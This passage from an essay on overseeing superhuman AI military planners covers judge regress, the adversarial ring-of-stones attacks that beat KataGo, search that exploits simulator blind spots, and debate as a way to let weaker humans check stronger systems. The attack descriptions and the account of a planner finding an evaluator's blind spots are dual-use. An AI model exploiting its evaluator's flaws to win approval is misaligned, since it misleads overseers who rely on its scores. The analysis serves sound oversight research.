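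In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) describes a good score on old records as an early step that can justify a trial but cannot replace one. Doctors can eventually run that trial because hospitals treat thousands of patients with sepsis. An army could have its AI strategist plan alongside the staff in every exercise, without showing the staff its plans, to see where the two disagree. To learn who was right, the army would also have to carry out some of the AI's plans, and an exercise can test them only against a mock enemy.

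### Who judges the judge

If the records contain nothing like the AI's plan, the remaining option is to have a simulator or another AI evaluate it, which leads to a regress.

1. Human experts may fail to see what is good about a plan that is better than any of theirs.
2. To establish its merit, an army therefore needs a simulator or an AI judge that is good enough to see it.
3. The army should not trust that judge without evidence that it is right about such plans.
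4. The evidence has to come either from real results or from another judge.
5. Real results are too few, and another judge would need the same kind of evidence.

In Go, the regress stops almost at once because the rules determine who has won, and a program can play millions of games to provide ample evidence that its judgment is good. A military simulator can also run millions of battles, but its designers wrote the rules that determine who wins them, so the army would eventually have to trust a judge that nobody had properly checked.

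Even in Go, a superhuman program can badly misjudge some positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The attacker did not win by being good at Go, and early versions lost to human amateurs. More computing did not solve the problem, since the attack could still succeed when KataGo's search made ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

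KataGo's developer then trained it on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attack won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more positions, but another attack won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, even though that version searched far more deeply. The attacks again relied on rings of stones, in shapes that a human can easily handle.

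KataGo would still be an excellent judge of ordinary games, because nobody in them is looking for its blind spots. A planning system may find the blind spots in its simulator without anyone intending it to, and the more plans it searches, the less its winning score can be trusted. Suppose a simulator badly overrates one plan in 1,000. An officer who tries five plans will almost certainly miss the overrated ones. A system that searches 100,000 plans for the highest score will come across about 100 of them and will probably pick one.

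A second AI judge would help only if it made different mistakes from the first, and it might not, since the same trick beat several Go programs. Human officers are weaker planners than a superhuman system, but they may notice a danger it misses, as a human Go player can notice a threatened ring of stones that the programs overlook. This is another reason to let officers veto the system's plans.

### When checking is easier than planning

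The regress arises only if a judge must be about as good as the planner, and often that isn't necessary. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 and 97 do. If military plans were like this, ordinary officers could judge the work of a superhuman system.

The staff can check some parts of a plan that they could never have found in time. For example, the system might search thousands of maps and photographs and discover a ford that the staff had missed. They can then send a scout to wade across. They can also check whether a bridge will carry a tank, whether the fuel will last and whether two columns need the same road at the same hour.

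The claim that a plan will defeat the enemy is harder to check because the enemy can choose how to respond. If he faces five decisions with ten options each, there are 100,000 possible sequences. The staff can reject the plan or send it back for changes if they find one plausible sequence that would ruin it. To approve it with the same confidence, they would have to know that no plausible sequence would ruin it. They can therefore find faults in a plan more easily than they can establish that it is good.

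A second AI could do much of the searching for them. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. Each tries to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge has to settle only the points they dispute. In their test, the judge was a simple program that had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters, each arguing for a different digit, took turns choosing them.

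The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. At the river, one AI might object that the enemy's reserve could reach the crossing in four hours, and the staff could check this against the distance and the state of the roads. The other might answer that the enemy commander will keep his reserve back because he expects an attack elsewhere. The staff cannot check this in the same way, yet the choice between 12 hours and 36 may depend on it.
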